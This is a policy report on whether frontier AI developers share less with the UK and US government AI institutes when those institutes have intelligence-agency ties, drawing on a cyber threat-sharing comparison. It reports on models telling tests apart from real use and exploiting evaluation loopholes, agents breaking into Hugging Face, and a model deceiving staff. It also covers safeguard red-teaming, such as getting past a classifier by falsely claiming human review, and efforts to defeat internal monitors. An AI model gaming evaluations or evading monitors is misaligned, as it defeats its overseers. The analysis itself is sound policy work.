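# Do intelligence ties make frontier AI developers less candid with government AI institutes?

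## Voluntary disclosure and why intelligence ties might reduce it

An AI institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models and advises the state on their risks. The British and American institutes depend largely on what developers such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI choose to give them, and both also work with intelligence agencies. The worry is that a developer may tell an institute less if it expects the information to reach an intelligence agency.

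Candor is how fully, early and accurately a developer tells an institute what it knows, beyond what the law requires. A company might hand over a model on time but leave out an internal test that alarmed its staff, or report that test in full but only a month after release. An intelligence tie is any link through which an institute shares staff, advice, testing or information with an intelligence agency. Onward sharing happens when an institute passes what a developer told it to another part of government or to another state. Either can occur without the other. An institute might employ a former intelligence official but pass on nothing developers tell it, or it might have no intelligence ties but share what it learns with a trade ministry.

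### The two institutes and what they receive

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, is a research organisation inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It says it has £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff, and that it can test leading models before their release. It also reports "privileged access" to how developers build their models, gained by working closely with them. Part of its stated job is to inform allied governments about new capabilities and risks, so developers should expect those governments to learn at least its general conclusions. Its interim director used to be Chief AI Officer at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency.

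The American institute began as the US AI Safety Institute, within NIST, the Commerce Department's standards agency. In June 2025 it became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), with new priorities that SSTI, a nonprofit that follows US science policy, summarised at the time. By November 2026 it was the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), the federal government having adopted "super intelligence" as its word for AI (Terrill, 2026, *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon*). This report calls it CAISI because most of the relevant events happened under that name. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* gives its current mandate as signing voluntary agreements with developers, leading unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, and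 coordinating with other agencies, including the Intelligence Community. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to Digital Watch's *CAISI expands frontier AI testing with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI*. Six months later, an Associated Press story, published by ABC News as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), described a tiny division with no permanent leader that had stopped publishing its research. The version in PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) added that its officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

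Developers can give these institutes three main things: access to models, internal findings and logs.

Developers can give an institute access to a model with or without its safeguards. If the safeguards are on, testers have the model that the public will get, and they can try to jailbreak it, which means getting it to do what the safeguards should block. Testing the model without safeguards shows what it could do for someone who had already got past them. An institute learns much more about the danger this way, but a developer has much more reason to be nervous about giving this kind of access.

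Internal findings are the unpublished results of a developer's own tests and investigations. Even an institute with good access needs them, because the developer has usually had the model for longer than any outside tester and has observed it in more settings. The *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), notes that models now more often distinguish test settings from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so a dangerous capability can go unnoticed before release.

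Logs are records of what a model or agent did, and sometimes of its reasoning. An agent is a model that uses tools to carry out tasks by itself. Logs matter most after something has gone wrong, when an institute wants to know what happened and not just what the developer concluded. They can also contain customers' data and the developer's code.

An institute with access can check things for itself, but it has to trust the developer's selection of findings and logs. A loss of candor would therefore probably begin with these, where outsiders are least likely to notice it.

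### How much developers share anyway

Most of this disclosure is voluntary. Bengio and colleagues mention two laws, the EU AI Act and California's SB 53, that require developers to share some information about risks. Both deal partly with safety frameworks, the documents in which companies describe how they will manage severe risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) explains that signatories of the EU's Code of Practice supply their frameworks to the EU AI Office. California makes large developers publish theirs and can fine them up to $1 million for each violation of their own framework. Neither arrangement sends internal findings to AISI or CAISI.

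Recent federal policy has remained voluntary. The White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August 2026 but had not released it when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* in September. On 29 September, the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI and the president of OpenAI signed an accord with President Trump. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) describes three steps: internal controls, an outside auditor to assess them, and a committee of the company's own board to read the auditor's reports. None of these steps commits a company to share information with an AI institute, and the White House announced no means of enforcement.

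The most careful count of how much developers share when intelligence agencies are not the issue concerns an earlier set of promises to the White House. In 2023 and 2024, sixteen companies signed eight voluntary commitments, including one to work toward sharing information, among companies and governments, about dangerous capabilities and attempts to get round safeguards. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each worded from the original text, and looked for evidence that each company had met each one. They accepted only what the companies had made public by 31 December 2024. Two researchers scored all 480 pairs of company and indicator separately, agreed on 75.6%, and settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors.

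The average company met 53% of the indicators, but the results on information sharing were very uneven. All sixteen companies had joined a forum for sharing information, but only seven (43.8%) belonged to one that demonstrably shared information about risks. Nine (56.3%) shared information with other companies. Two (12.5%), OpenAI and Anthropic, got credit for sharing information with government because they had memoranda of understanding with the US AI Safety Institute that let it test their models.

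This number could understate or overstate how much companies share. To earn the point, a company had to share something non-public and leave public evidence of having done so, so a company that shared discreetly could easily score zero. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a zero means only that they found no public proof, and that some companies may lack the authority to reveal what they have told a government. But a signed agreement is a generous test of sharing, because it shows only that a channel exists, not how much information passes through it. Several of the sixteen companies, such as Adobe and Salesforce, also had less to share than a company at the frontier, so the zeros for Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon are more informative.

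Still, intelligence ties probably don't explain much of this. The available channel was a civilian institute in the Commerce Department, and disclosure was already low in a scoring period that ended about a year and a half before the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, took on a role in testing models. The number of companies that would pass the same test has also since risen to at least four of the sixteen, after NIST announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026.

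Companies' written promises to share information are about as uneven as their practice. Stelling and colleagues scored the safety frameworks of twelve companies on 65 criteria, one of which was a commitment to share information with peers and government. Anthropic and G42, an Emirati company, scored 90% on it, Amazon 75%, Google DeepMind 50% and OpenAI 10%. Seven of the twelve scored 25% or less, typically because they wrote "may" or "aim to", or because they described seeking advice from outsiders but never informing them. In its framework, Anthropic promised to notify a US government body if a model needed stronger protections than its existing standard, and to tell AI safety institutes about worrying capabilities related to weapons of mass destruction. A company's promises can differ from its practice, so neither is a good measure of the other. OpenAI, for example, was one of only two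 companies with a documented channel to government in 2024, yet it specified almost nothing in its framework about what it would send.

Companies can also weaken their promises without any visible cause. In February 2025, xAI's framework committed the company to notify law enforcement immediately in certain cases. By August, the wording had changed to "may notify". Stelling and colleagues found no published explanation for the change, and they caution that a company's internal practice may not have changed with its wording. If a new intelligence tie had appeared that summer, someone would surely have linked it to the new wording.

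Bengio and colleagues list training data, safety problems that arose during development, and the results of internal evaluations as information developers keep to themselves. Leading companies also have internal systems more capable than any available to the public. Bengio and colleagues accept several legitimate reasons for withholding training data, including protecting intellectual property, staying ahead of competitors and keeping models secure. They add that withholding it can also hide bad practice, such as training on copyrighted or unlicensed material. All of these reasons would apply even to an institute with no intelligence ties.

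### Forms of intelligence tie

Ties differ in how directly a disclosure can reach an agency. The weakest is having a former official on the staff, like AISI's interim director. This doesn't require anyone to pass on what a developer says, though the developer may suspect that old colleagues still talk. Advice is a closer tie, but an agency's experts can help design a test of hacking skill, for example, without seeing the results. Serving officials who take part in the testing do see results, and perhaps the model too. CAISI's mandate allows this, since it covers conducting evaluations with the Intelligence Community as well as developing methods. A standing arrangement to pass on information goes further still, because the agency then learns things from developers it has never dealt with.

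In the closest kind of tie, the intelligence agency runs the tests itself. The NSA has had a testing role of this sort in the United States since June 2026. Onward sharing then hardly matters, because the agency receives the information directly.

A developer may fear that an institute will pass on what it discloses even if the institute has no intelligence ties. CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which also administers export controls on commercial technology, and CAISI staff now report informally to a White House office. AISI briefs allied governments. A developer with something to hide from the rest of government therefore had reasons for caution before any intelligence agency was involved, so the question is how much an intelligence tie adds to that caution.

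### The three worries

**Intelligence ties give commercial secrets more ways to leak.** When a developer lends an institute a model without safeguards, or explains how its safeguards work, the institute may pass some of this to an agency that is helping with the tests. More people then hold the secret, possibly including contractors and partners abroad, and any of them could leak it to a competitor or have it stolen. The developer may never learn who they are, because agencies classify that information. It cannot easily check whether they kept to the terms, or sue if they did not.

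An intelligence tie adds secrecy here, but information could leak without any intelligence agency being involved. AISI's chief scientist and research director have between them led teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and its chief technology officer used to lead OpenAI's governance team. A developer afraid of its rivals might well worry more about people who have worked for those rivals than about GCHQ. Intelligence agencies also have long experience guarding secrets, so the tie could even help with security in the narrow sense.

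Disclosures can trigger export controls. Suppose a developer finds that its new model is unusually good at breaking into computer systems, and tells the institute. The institute tells a national security agency, which concludes that foreigners should not have the model, and the government restricts who may use it. The developer loses customers and perhaps the whole release. Such restrictions do happen. The US government issued an export-control order against Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models in June 2026, whether or not a disclosure prompted it.

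This looks like the most serious of the three because it has the greatest effect on the findings an institute most needs. The more alarming a result is, the more likely it is to lead to a restriction, so a developer that responds to this incentive will be frank about everything except the results that matter. An intelligence tie adds a reader who is looking for such results and has influence over what happens next.

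**Disclosed findings can damage a developer's reputation.** A developer might report that its model deceived testers, or that an agent got out of its test environment. If the finding passes to another office, it could then reach a congressional committee, a court or a newspaper, and customers and investors would read it without the context the developer would have supplied.

Lawsuits give developers another reason to withhold findings, one that has little to do with intelligence agencies. Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (September 2026) that Anthropic had warned of "significant and unpredictable legal claims" in the prospectus for its share offering. OpenAI already faced a class action over an incident in which its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The New York Times had also obtained, without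 help from any institute, company emails about security concerns at OpenAI before the incident. If anything, an embarrassing finding is safer with an agency that never publishes than with an institute that does, so an intelligence tie could either increase or reduce developers' worry about lawsuits.

### An illustrative decision rule

A simple rule shows how these pressures combine. It is purely illustrative: nobody has measured the quantities, and the numbers below are inventions.

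Suppose a developer has a worrying test result. If it tells the institute, it gains a benefit *B*, such as help with the problem or goodwill. It also runs a chance *q* that the disclosure leads to action against it, at a cost *C*. Telling is therefore worth *B* − *qC*. If it stays silent, there is a chance *d* that the government learns anyway and a penalty *S* for having kept quiet, so silence is worth −*dS*. The developer discloses when telling is worth more, which is when

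*B* + *dS* > *qC*.

Take *d* = 0.3, *S* = 10 and *C* = 40 throughout.

| Situation | *B* | *q* | *B* + *dS* | *qC* | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak tie | 2 | 0.05 | 5 | 2 | Disclose |
| Stronger tie, no added benefit | 2 | 0.15 | 5 | 6 | Stay silent |
| Stronger tie, with added benefit | 5 | 0.15 | 8 | 6 | Disclose |

Raising *q* from 0.05 to 0.15 is enough to make the developer stop disclosing, since the threshold is 0.125. But the same tie may also benefit the developer. An agency can tell it who is trying to steal its models (threat intelligence), or test for dangers that the developer lacks the expertise to assess. If that raises *B* from 2 to 5, the developer discloses again, and *q* would have to pass 0.2 before it stopped.

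A tie can also raise *d*, because an intelligence agency has its own sources, and a developer that expects to be found out has less to gain from silence. In the middle row, any *d* above 0.4 would restore disclosure without any added benefit. So the rule doesn't determine in general whether ties reduce candor. That depends on whether the tie changes the right side of the inequality more than the left.

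The value of 10 for the penalty *S* may be too high, which would make the current arrangements look better than they are. In a voluntary system, there is no fine for saying nothing, and a developer caught withholding information loses mainly goodwill. If *S* is zero, even the weak tie in the top row leaves the developer exactly indifferent between disclosing and withholding, with 2 on each side.

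Disclosure also depends on the developer's own estimate of *q*. A company that does not know where its information will go has to guess, and a cautious company will guess high. Clear limits on onward sharing could therefore increase disclosure even if the institute had never meant to pass anything on.

A developer can decide item by item what to disclose to an institute. Giving access to a model with its safeguards on carries little risk of government action, while sharing the log of an agent's break-in carries considerable risk. If intelligence ties do reduce candor, developers will probably keep providing and publicizing access but share less detailed findings and logs.

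### What would count as evidence

It would support the worry that intelligence ties reduce voluntary disclosure if a developer shared less with an institute after that institute's intelligence tie grew, or shared more with an evaluator that had no tie than with one that did. Either observation would count only if trade secrets, export controls, lawsuits, reputation, and pressure from the developer's own government could be ruled out as causes.

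The before-and-after comparison is hard to interpret in the United States because the NSA's testing role, the order against Anthropic's models, the Hugging Face break-in and the lawsuits that followed all fell within a few months of 2026, and CAISI had no permanent leader by the end of the year. If developers told CAISI less that autumn, any of these could be the reason.

Comparing evaluators has a different weakness. The outside auditors in the September accord would have no intelligence tie, and developers may well disclose more to them. But auditors work under contract and cannot restrict exports, so greater candor with them might show only that companies are wary of governments in general. A fairer comparison would be between two government institutes with similar expertise, one with a close tie and one without, evaluating the same developer. Expertise would be hard to match, because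 an intelligence agency's specialists are one reason for a developer to want the tie.

Smaller clues may be more informative than either comparison on its own. A developer might say it withheld information because the institute could pass it to intelligence agencies, ideally before a dispute gave the developer a motive to say so. Or it might refuse to share an item, then hand it over a month later once the institute had promised in writing to keep it from the agencies. It would be evidence against the worry if an institute's intelligence ties grew while developers kept sharing findings and logs as fully and as early as before.

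## Cyber threat sharing: how companies treated earlier links to intelligence agencies

Since 2016, American companies have been able to send technical information to a government system that automatically passes it on to intelligence agencies. Most of it is cyber threat indicators, which are signs of an attack such as a malicious internet address or a piece of malware. Congress authorized this sharing in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, two years after Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, revealed the extent of the agency's surveillance. The main worries at the time were privacy and how to limit the government's use of the information, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026).

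### How an indicator reaches the NSA

Companies send indicators through a system run by the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the civilian Department of Homeland Security. People call the Act CISA 2015 to distinguish it from the agency, which has the same initials.

Homeland Security has to relay each indicator automatically to the departments of Commerce, Defense (which includes the NSA), Energy, Justice and the Treasury, and to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. Under the Act's text in the U.S. Code, Homeland Security cannot leave the Defense Department out, because any control that delays or alters an indicator needs the unanimous agreement of the heads of all these bodies and must apply to all of them equally. If a company gives an indicator to another agency first, the same group must still receive it as quickly as practicable.

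Congress did keep the NSA from collecting the information directly. The president may name a second agency to receive indicators from companies, but the Act excludes the Defense Department, including the NSA. In its guidance for companies, CISA (2024) also promises not to reveal a sender's identity to other participants without consent. An NSA analyst could therefore see a malicious address without learning which company had found it.

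### What the Act protects

The first protection is against lawsuits. Courts must promptly dismiss any suit against a private company for sharing an indicator in line with the Act. When a company shares with the government, this protection generally applies only if it uses the Homeland Security system. There are exceptions for follow-up conversations about an indicator already shared and for conversations with the company's own regulator. CISA warns that a company that goes to another agency first doesn't get this protection, even if that agency immediately forwards the indicator to Homeland Security. Companies therefore have a legal reason to share through Homeland Security, a civilian agency, rather than directly with the NSA.

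Shared indicators are also exempt from disclosure under federal, state and local public-records laws, and officials have no discretion to release them.

The limits on regulatory use are nearly as strong. Federal, state and local governments may not use a shared indicator to regulate a company's lawful activities, including through enforcement action. Regulators may use indicators when they write cybersecurity rules, though CISA notes that Congress meant this exception to be narrow. Criminal investigators can use indicators more freely, to pursue specific threats of death or serious economic harm, serious threats to children, and crimes such as fraud, espionage and the theft of trade secrets.

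A company that shares a cyber threat indicator keeps any trade-secret protection and legal privilege it had. It can also designate the material as its own proprietary information, and the government must then treat it that way.

Companies do not have to share threat indicators. Under a later section of the U.S. Code, an agency cannot make a grant or contract conditional on sharing, or refuse to send indicators to a company that contributes none.

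In the decision rule above, the Act lowers *q*, the chance that a disclosure leads to action against the company, and leaves the intelligence tie in place. It does much less to raise *B*, the benefit of disclosing, because a company can receive the government's indicators whether or not it shares its own.

The protections cover only indicators and defensive measures, which are techniques for detecting or blocking attacks. CISA cautions that the full contents of a hacked computer, or network logs shared in bulk, may fall outside the Act. Before sharing, a company has to extract the relevant items and remove any personal information it knows is unrelated to the threat.

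### Who took part

The government's system is called Automated Indicator Sharing. The Department of Homeland Security's Office of Inspector General (DHS OIG) has audited it every two years. DHS OIG's *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025) gives the number of participants for each year since the system began. Non-federal participants are mostly companies, but also include state and local governments and industry sharing groups.

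| Year | Non-federal participants | Federal participants | Indicators and defensive measures shared (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 74 | 30 | no figure |
| 2017 | 155 | 33 | 1.7 |
| 2018 | 219 | 33 | 4.4 |
| 2019 | 223 | 45 | 4.6 |
| 2020 | 252 | 52 | 12.0 |
| 2021 | 129 | 21 | 9.9 |
| 2022 | 117 | 18 | 0.8 |
| 2023 | 71 | 17 | 1.1 |
| 2024 | 87 | 18 | 10.3 |

Fear of intelligence agencies does not explain the large fall in participation after 2020 well. The Defense Department was on the distribution list throughout, including the four years in which participation more than tripled. Federal agencies had much less reason to worry about the NSA, yet the number taking part fell by about 65% between 2020 and 2024, the same rate as for other participants.

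The auditors gave more mundane explanations. In 2025, DHS OIG criticised CISA for inadequate outreach to potential participants. Participants interviewed for an earlier DHS OIG report, *Additional Progress Needed to Improve Information Sharing under the Cybersecurity Act* (2022), complained that most indicators came without enough context to act on. The auditors attributed this to the system's limited functions, a shortage of staff and external factors.

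The volume of indicators depended heavily on one or two contributors. It fell by 93% between 2020 and 2022, largely because a single federal agency stopped contributing, according to FedScoop's *CISA’s outreach issues hinder threat-sharing service, watchdog says*. The Record's *CISA pledges to resolve issues with threat sharing system after watchdog report* attributes that agency's decision to unspecified security concerns. The only important participant known to have withdrawn over security was therefore a government agency. When the volume recovered in 2024, one private cybersecurity platform supplied 89% of the indicators in the collection open to all participants.

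Participation is also a weak measure of candor, because a company can join just to receive indicators. Many seem to have done so. DHS OIG's *DHS Made Limited Progress to Improve Information Sharing under the Cybersecurity Act* (2020) found that only a limited number of participants sent indicators to CISA, and the Congressional Research Service says the system mainly distributes indicators from government agencies. Fear of where the information would go could explain this reluctance, as could the lack of any reward for contributing. The auditors' survey for their 2025 audit can't show which explanation is right, because only ten of the 135 participants they approached replied. All ten were private organisations, and those interviewed called the system useful.

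### When the protections lapsed

The Act was due to last ten years and expired on 30 September 2025. Congress revived it on 12 November, but only until 30 January 2026 (Inside Privacy). It lapsed again for a few days before the president signed a renewal on 3 February that ran to the end of September (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Congress Extends CISA 2015 Through September 2026*, 2026) and applied retroactively from the original expiry (*Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September*). A stopgap funding bill then extended it to 11 December 2026 (DiMolfetta, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*, 2026).

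Whether the Act survives beyond that date depends on a dispute over social media speech, which has little to do with intelligence. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee, will support a long renewal only if it comes with new limits on government pressure over such speech. At the start of November, the House's version of the annual defense bill contained a ten-year extension and the Senate's did not, according to Starks (2026), in *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*. Thirty-five business groups had just written to Congress in favour of the ten years. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, also want a long renewal, so that a sharing centre for AI threats can be built on it.

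The business groups' letter is modest evidence against the worry that intelligence ties make companies less candid. If companies thought the drawbacks of the NSA link outweighed the benefits of the legal protections, their trade associations would be unlikely to campaign to renew both for another decade. But participation is voluntary, so companies that dislike the arrangement lose nothing by supporting renewal.

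The lapses are a rough test of how much the protections matter, because CISA had no immediate plans to shut the system down if the Act expired. In Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026), Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a membership organisation through which companies share threat intelligence, said he had not seen "too much change" in sharing. He thought the uncertainty might have discouraged organisations from starting to share or from sharing more. His members had already committed to sharing, so they are probably the companies least likely to stop. After the first lapse, Cybersecurity Dive suggested that businesses that had stopped sharing might not resume for an extension of only two months, but nobody seems to have counted how many had stopped.

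### Britain's approach

In Britain, companies deal directly with an intelligence agency. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which is part of GCHQ, asks organisations under attack to report to it in confidence. GCHQ is outside the Freedom of Information Act, so journalists cannot use that law to get the reports from the NCSC, which is an advantage for companies worried about publicity.

Companies had a more obvious reason to hesitate before asking the NCSC for help. A business that loses personal data may have to tell the Information Commissioner's Office, the data-protection regulator, which can fine it. If the NCSC told the regulator what it learned while helping with an attack, asking for help could make a fine more likely.

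In September 2023, the NCSC and the regulator signed a memorandum of understanding that addressed this. The NCSC agreed not to share information with the regulator from an organisation it was helping with an incident unless it had first sought that organisation's consent. The regulator agreed to explore how engaging with the NCSC could reduce a company's penalty. The regulator can also send information to the NCSC, usually in anonymous and aggregated form, with more detail for incidents of national significance.

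The memorandum therefore protects companies from the regulator but does not restrict what the NCSC tells the rest of GCHQ. The officials involved presumably thought that fines were the bigger deterrent to sharing information. Their judgment deserves some weight because they dealt with companies in trouble every week, but they were unlikely to conclude that GCHQ was the problem.

It is hard to tell whether the agreement led to more reporting. The NCSC says it received about 1,200 reports in the year to August 2022, about 2,000 in the year to August 2023, just before the agreement, and about 2,000 again in the following year. A large effect should have been visible, but the number of reports also depends on the number of attacks, and nobody knows how many attacks companies did not report.

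### Why companies withhold

No one appears to have published a survey in which companies rank intelligence agencies against regulators, lawsuits and publicity as reasons for keeping quiet. The closest is the British government's regular survey of cyber breaches, in which businesses explain why they did not report their most disruptive breach to anyone outside the company. They usually say the breach was too minor, which reveals little about why companies keep quiet about serious attacks.

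The other evidence is indirect, and most of it suggests that companies were worried about courts and regulators. The Congressional Research Service's *Cybersecurity and Information Sharing*, an older legal analysis, singles out liability among the many reasons companies might have for declining to share. The business groups that want the Act renewed stress legal certainty. But lobbyists ask for what Congress might plausibly grant, and protection from lawsuits is much easier to get than removing the Defense Department from the distribution list. Companies may also be reluctant to say in public that they distrust an intelligence agency whose help they might need.

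The government's record may have reassured some companies. GAO, the congressional audit office, reported that all seven agencies had developed the procedures the Act requires, and the Congressional Research Service notes that recent inspector general reviews found no personal information shared in violation of the Act. These reviews checked compliance with the Act, so they could not show how companies felt about the NSA receiving information lawfully.

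### How far the comparison carries to AI

A threat indicator usually concerns an attacker, so a company that reports a malicious address admits at most that someone tried to break in, and other companies benefit from knowing. But an AI developer's internal finding concerns its own product, which the government may restrict if the finding is alarming. Companies' willingness to share indicators in a system linked to the NSA is therefore weak evidence that AI developers would share findings on the same terms.

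AI developers are also much harder to keep anonymous. CISA can hide which company reported an indicator by removing its name, because hundreds of companies might have seen the same malware. Only a few companies build frontier models, and a useful account of a dangerous capability would usually identify the model. To qualify for the Act's protections, a company also has to remove most of the context that makes its logs useful to an AI institute. The Act could cover information about an attack on an AI developer, such as an attempt to steal its model, but probably not most of what the developer learns about the model's behaviour.

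Reports to the NCSC are a closer match, because a company that has been hacked may have to reveal its own mistakes. British officials encouraged these reports with confidentiality and the prospect of lower fines. The US Congress, by contrast, passed a separate law in 2022 that requires certain organisations in critical infrastructure to report cyber incidents and ransom payments. The Congressional Research Service interprets this as a substantive change in which the government decided it needed to require reports to get a more complete picture of attacks across the country.

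## The UK AI Security Institute: wide access alongside ties to GCHQ

### Ties to GCHQ and the rest of government

The British institute's links to GCHQ are older than the institute. Its predecessor was a small government team called the Frontier AI Taskforce, chaired by the technology investor Ian Hogarth. Hogarth's *First progress report* (2023), published that September, introduced an advisory board drawn from AI research and national security. The UK government's list of members included Anne Keast-Butler, the director of GCHQ, and the deputy national security adviser responsible for intelligence. Both were still on the board in May 2024, according to the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024).

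National security officials went beyond advising the institute and worked alongside the AI researchers who ran its early tests, according to TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025).

On 14 February 2025, the government replaced "Safety" with "Security" in the institute's name. Its *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* (2025) promised work with the national security community, including the NCSC, and with the Ministry of Defence's research laboratory. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said the institute's work would not change. In a letter to a parliamentary committee ten days later, Kyle (2025) wrote that the institute would "continue" to work closely with partners across government, so the renaming probably publicised existing ties more than it created new ones.

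The ties became easier to see after that. In September 2025, the institute published work with the NCSC on whether the methods companies use to handle reports of software flaws would also work for AI safeguards. They worked together again in spring 2026 on how defenders can use frontier AI. The institute's *Updates on AISI's work* lists both pieces and shows that Adam Beaumont, GCHQ's former chief AI officer, was the institute's director by December 2025.

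That December, the government also made its plainest statement about sharing the institute's findings with others. The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) says that findings from the institute's evaluations inform its day-to-day dealings with AI companies, national security partners and foreign counterparts. Developers who read it had no reason to assume that test results would stay inside the institute.

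In July 2026 the government announced in its *Machinery of Government changes* that responsibility for the institute would move from the science department to the Cabinet Office, bringing it closer to the Prime Minister. The move was part of a wider reorganisation of AI policy.

### The access dispute of 2023 and 2024

Model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, were the first thing developers refused to hand over. In May 2023 Rishi Sunak, then Prime Minister, persuaded the heads of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI to give his government early access to new models, without settling what access meant. When officials asked for weights, TIME reports, the companies would not consider it. Giving weights to one government would make it harder to refuse others, and the companies had spent millions of dollars protecting the weights from theft. Officials soon realised they could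 run the tests they wanted through a chat interface, and dropped the request.

Testing on the companies' own computers meant that a company could watch the tests and adjust its model to pass them. The companies therefore agreed not to log the institute's tests or require individual testers to identify themselves. In return, the testers agreed not to enter classified information. They asked about harmless substitutes instead, such as experiments on a safe virus, to see whether a model could help with a dangerous one. So from the beginning, developers could not see everything the institute learned about their models.

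In April 2024, Politico reported that most leading developers had not provided the access Sunak had announced at the Bletchley Park summit the previous November. According to a summary in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter*, only Google DeepMind had shared models with the institute before release, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had not. Anthropic had released Claude 3, then the most powerful public model, without giving the institute time to test it.

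The companies gave several reasons. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, called testing before release "a nice idea but very difficult to implement". A Meta spokesperson argued that an American company should only have to follow American rules. Other sources at the labs worried that trade secrets would leak and that testing would delay releases.

None of these reasons mentions GCHQ, although its director had been on the advisory board for more than six months by then. A spokesperson might avoid criticising an intelligence agency in public, but the other sources had less need for tact and still cited trade secrets and delays. Some of those worried about leaks may have had GCHQ in mind, but if so, the same worry didn't stop Google DeepMind.

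It is also unclear how much the companies had promised. Sunak had announced that governments and companies would jointly test models before release, but nobody published the terms. Readers of the newsletter disputed whether any specific commitment existed. The AI Security Institute said in May 2024 that it had tested one frontier model before release and had seen "real engagement" from leading companies. The House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2024) said the reported problems, if accurate, would be "a major concern". The committee wanted ministers to name any developer that had refused access and give its reasons, according to Computer Weekly's *Next UK government must be prepared to legislate on AI, say MPs*.

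Access improved later that year. The institute tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release, both times jointly with its American counterpart.

### The safeguard tests of 2025

Developers shared much more in 2025, when the institute helped Anthropic and OpenAI find weaknesses in their safeguards. Both companies described this work on 12 September, in posts that also covered CAISI. The institute confirmed in *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* that both had supplied non-public tools and details of their safeguards.

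OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) reports that from May the British institute's testers had unreleased prototypes of safeguards against biological misuse, versions of models with certain guardrails removed, and OpenAI's internal policy guidance on such misuse. They could also read the reasoning of the AI monitors that check conversations for danger, which helped them find gaps more quickly. OpenAI switched off individual protections and the system that bans suspicious accounts so testers could examine one part at a time.

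The two teams met about once a week until the release of GPT-5 in August. The institute submitted more than a dozen detailed reports of vulnerabilities, and OpenAI responded by changing its products, how it enforced its policies and how it trained its classifiers, AI systems that screen for harmful content. By the end, testers needed sophisticated techniques to find a universal jailbreak (a single method that works on many harmful requests), and their attempts set off many warnings.

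According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the company gave both institutes early versions of its classifiers and models ranging from unprotected to fully safeguarded. It also shared descriptions of how the safeguards fit together, reports on the safeguards, and the vulnerabilities it had already documented. Testers could see the classifiers' scores in real time. In one case, they got past a classifier by falsely stating that a human had already reviewed the content. In another, they hid harmful exchanges so well that Anthropic restructured its safeguards instead of only blocking that method.

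This is good evidence of candor because, besides access, Anthropic shared lists of known vulnerabilities, which are internal findings, and OpenAI shared its monitors' reasoning, which is a kind of log. Still, these disclosures were about how outsiders might misuse a model, a problem the companies wanted help with. A company might be less forthcoming about an internal test in which its own model had deceived its staff.

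The institute did get some access relevant to that subject. In November 2025 it published tests of whether Anthropic's models, including an unreleased version of Claude Opus 4.5, behaved as intended. By July 2026 it was also trying to defeat the monitors that frontier companies use internally.

### Google DeepMind's uneven record

Google DeepMind, the exception in 2024, became less forthcoming in 2025. *60 U.K. lawmakers accuse Google of breaking AI safety pledge* reports that the company did not give the institute access to Gemini 2.5 Pro before releasing it in March. A spokesperson said the company had shared the model with the institute, evidently after the release. In late August, sixty lawmakers, including a former defence secretary, complained that Google had released the model without publishing details of its safety testing.

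The release came the month after the institute changed its name, which would fit with closer security ties having made Google more cautious. But Google DeepMind had given the institute access in its first months, when GCHQ's director was already an adviser, and did so again for Gemini 3 later in 2025, when the ties were stronger. Hersey (2025), in *AI giants are shying from safety pledges and pushing voluntary model testing*, reports that civil society groups blamed the company's new way of releasing models.

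On 11 December 2025 Google DeepMind signed a memorandum of understanding with the institute to expand their joint research. This is a sign of goodwill, but a research agreement is not a promise to hand over every new model before release.

### The tests of Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Mythos Preview but did not release it to the public because it feared people would use the model to find and exploit security flaws. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a New York Times article reprinted in The Star, reports that the British institute was the only government body outside the United States to get access for safety testing. The institute published results six days after the announcement.

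The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes two kinds of test. In the simpler kind, a model has to break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Mythos Preview succeeded in 73% of attempts at expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. The harder kind simulates an attack on a whole network. One simulation, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps and would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, doing so in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

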